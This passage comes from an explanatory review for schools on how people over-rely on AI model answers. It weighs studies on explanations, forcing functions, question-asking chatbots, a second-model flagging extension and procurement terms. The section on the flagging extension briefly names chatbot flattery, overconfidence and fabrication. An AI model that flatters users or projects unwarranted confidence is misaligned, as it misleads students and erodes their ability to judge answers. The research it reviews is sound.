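| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

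Palod and colleagues call the share of accepted answers that were wrong "false trust". It was lowest among people who saw both sides. The researchers conclude that only this format improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support that. People who saw the full reasoning text had about the same d′, a measure of that ability, but accepted more answers, both right and wrong. False trust was also lower with every kind of explanation than with none.

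Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so it could be off by roughly 10 points, and the differences between formats may be due to chance. If the differences are real, arguments on both sides would suit tasks where believing a false answer is worse than rejecting a true one. Students can already ask any assistant for the best case against its answer, but a student who doesn't suspect a mistake has no reason to ask.

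### Making people think before they accept

Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and enforced pauses to interrupt hasty decisions. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos applied the idea to advice from AI. These designs, called cognitive forcing functions, can, for example, make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. They reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did, but people tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

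Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Schools would presumably most want to help students like that.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forced reflection with a language model in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 British and American adults five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o. Three of the five contained planted errors. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth did neither.

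People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who considered a changed step, but neither group differed clearly from people who were given no questions. Participants still rated considering a changed step as the more helpful exercise.

In a second analysis, which adjusted for people's traits and for the task, the result was reversed. The odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high for people who looked for assumptions as for people with no questions. But in the same analysis, the flawed drafts were easier to judge than the sound ones, which contradicts the raw results, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. If they did, the corrected result would favour looking for assumptions. As it stands, the experiment doesn't establish whether forced reflection helps.

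### Assistants that ask questions

An assistant can improve a student's immediate answers without improving the student's judgment. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 adults for four weeks at the MIT Media Lab. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the truth, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

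The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items participants discussed with it, but their unaided skill did not improve. When they judged new items right after the chatbot sessions, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, published in June 2026, compares this decline with the way satellite navigation has weakened people's sense of direction. The evidence for lasting harm is weaker than that comparison suggests. By week four, accuracy before participants used the chatbot that day had fallen by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. People may also have been tired by the end of a session. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so harder news items or a loss of interest could also explain the decline.

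The researchers had removed the items their system got wrong, so following the chatbot was nearly always right. The experiment shows that people can benefit from good advice without learning to manage on their own, much as the mathematics students in Turkey did with a standard assistant.

The chatbot's conversational style may have mattered. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions were better at spotting fakes unaided (r = 0.46), while those whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start were worse (r = −0.31). MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* cites this as a reason to design assistants that guide people through the reasoning. But the researchers didn't assign people to different styles of conversation, and the accuracy scores appear to include the first session, before anyone had talked to the chatbot. People who were already good at the task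 may have drawn more questions from it.

The Turkish trial of an assistant that gave hints is better evidence that design matters, because it assigned students at random. In the MIT study, accuracy during the conversations was slightly lower with guiding questions, although this could be chance. Danry told MIT News that "it's very much a trade-off between speed and effort."

### Flags from a second model

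Users can add warnings to an assistant without waiting for its maker to do so. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that sends each chatbot reply to a model from a different company for review. A small label under the reply shows whether the reviewing model found a problem, such as overconfidence, flattery or a possible fabrication. Clicking the label opens an explanation and highlights the relevant passage.

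Forty-five frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude tried the extension for two weeks. In the first week it recorded problems without showing them, and in the second it displayed them. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 users said it had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behavior changed much less. They asked for a source, questioned a fact or disputed the reply after 8.7% of the flagged replies in the first week and 10.8% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

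The labels may also have encouraged some users to check less. Participants reported slightly less checking of several kinds during the second week, though only the drop in seeking other viewpoints was statistically clear. One participant felt more comfortable trusting replies without a flag. That trust would be reasonable only if the reviewing model rarely missed problems. When the researchers tested the model on 100 conversations, it agreed with them about whether there was a problem only 75% of the time. An independent human reviewer agreed 71% of the time, partly because people disagree about what counts as a problem.

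The extension flagged about 44% of replies, mostly for minor concerns. Students who see that many flags can't investigate them all and may soon ignore them. The study lasted only two weeks and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether students start ignoring the flags.

### What people do in ordinary conversations

Participants in laboratory studies know they are being asked for their judgment. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) instead examined 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies from real conversations recorded between 2023 and 2025. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users visibly questioned or disputed 28.7% of these answers.

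About 32% of the checkable answers appealed to an authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. Some of this gap comes from mistakes by the software that detected appeals to authority, and from saved records that had lost some of the links users originally saw. Even so, a student can't check a claim that "studies show" something without knowing which studies the answer means.

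Users were slightly more likely to ask for evidence or confirmation after an answer that expressed uncertainty. The odds that they asked rather than carried on were about 10% higher, after adjusting for the topic, the model and the length of the answer. The odds that they disputed the answer were about 4% higher. The shift towards asking rather than disputing was stronger in technical help, perhaps because a user who is fixing a computer can act on a clarification at once.

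These differences are small compared with the effect of "I'm not sure" in the 2024 experiment. But Biswas and Lin saw only what users typed, so someone who checked a textbook and carried on without mentioning it counts as having accepted the answer. The data also don't show which answers were right, so more questioning doesn't necessarily mean better judgment.

### Why companies may not adopt what works

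A company that wants people to keep using its assistant has a reason to make it seem reliable. In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw "I'm not sure" rated their willingness to use the system again at 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no expressions of doubt. The impersonal wording didn't reduce willingness in this way, but it also improved accuracy less. Participants in the study by Palod and colleagues rated 83% of one-sided explanations as helpful, compared with 72% of those that argued both sides.

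Elangovan and colleagues argue that, because of these incentives, someone other than a chatbot's maker should oversee it. Their browser extension is one way to do this, but it sends users' conversations to another company, which a school would have to justify to parents. It also works with only two chatbots in one desktop browser, so a student can avoid it by using a phone.

What users like only partly conflicts with what helps them rely on a chatbot appropriately. In the 2025 experiment, people gave the highest ratings to answers with both an explanation and links, and the links also helped them rely on the answers more appropriately. A company could therefore compete by providing sources without making its product less pleasant to use.

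A school that buys an excellent assistant still controls only part of what its students use. If the school's assistant marks its doubtful answers and the one on a student's phone doesn't, the student may assume that the phone's unmarked answers are reliable. Students would therefore need a lesson on what the marks mean and on why an unmarked answer from another assistant may still be doubtful.

### What a school can require

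A school has the most influence over an assistant before it signs the contract. It could ask for:

- Error rates on its own material. Teachers supply questions with known answers from several subjects, and the company reports the share wrong for each kind of task. It repeats the test, and tells the school, whenever it changes the model.
- The same figures for any confidence signal. Suppose the assistant answers 300 questions and marks 45 answers as doubtful, of which 18 are wrong, while 12 of the other 255 are wrong. The true error rates are then probably between 27% and 55% for marked answers and between 3% and 8% for the rest, so the signal is worth teaching. If the two ranges were much the same, the school should ask the company to switch the signal off.
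- Links that lead to the passage supporting each claim. Kim and colleagues suggest placing them above the explanation, since people may look at sources less once an explanation has satisfied them.
- A practice mode that teachers control, in which the assistant asks for the student's own attempt and gives hints before a full solution.
- A trial with students, run by evaluators the company can't overrule. It should report how many right answers students rejected as well as how many wrong ones they accepted, and how they did later without the assistant.

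No study has tested these terms as a package, and a single school may be too small a customer to get them. A large district or a national programme such as Estonia's has more bargaining power. A school that can't get the figures can still test the assistant on the 300 questions during a free trial.
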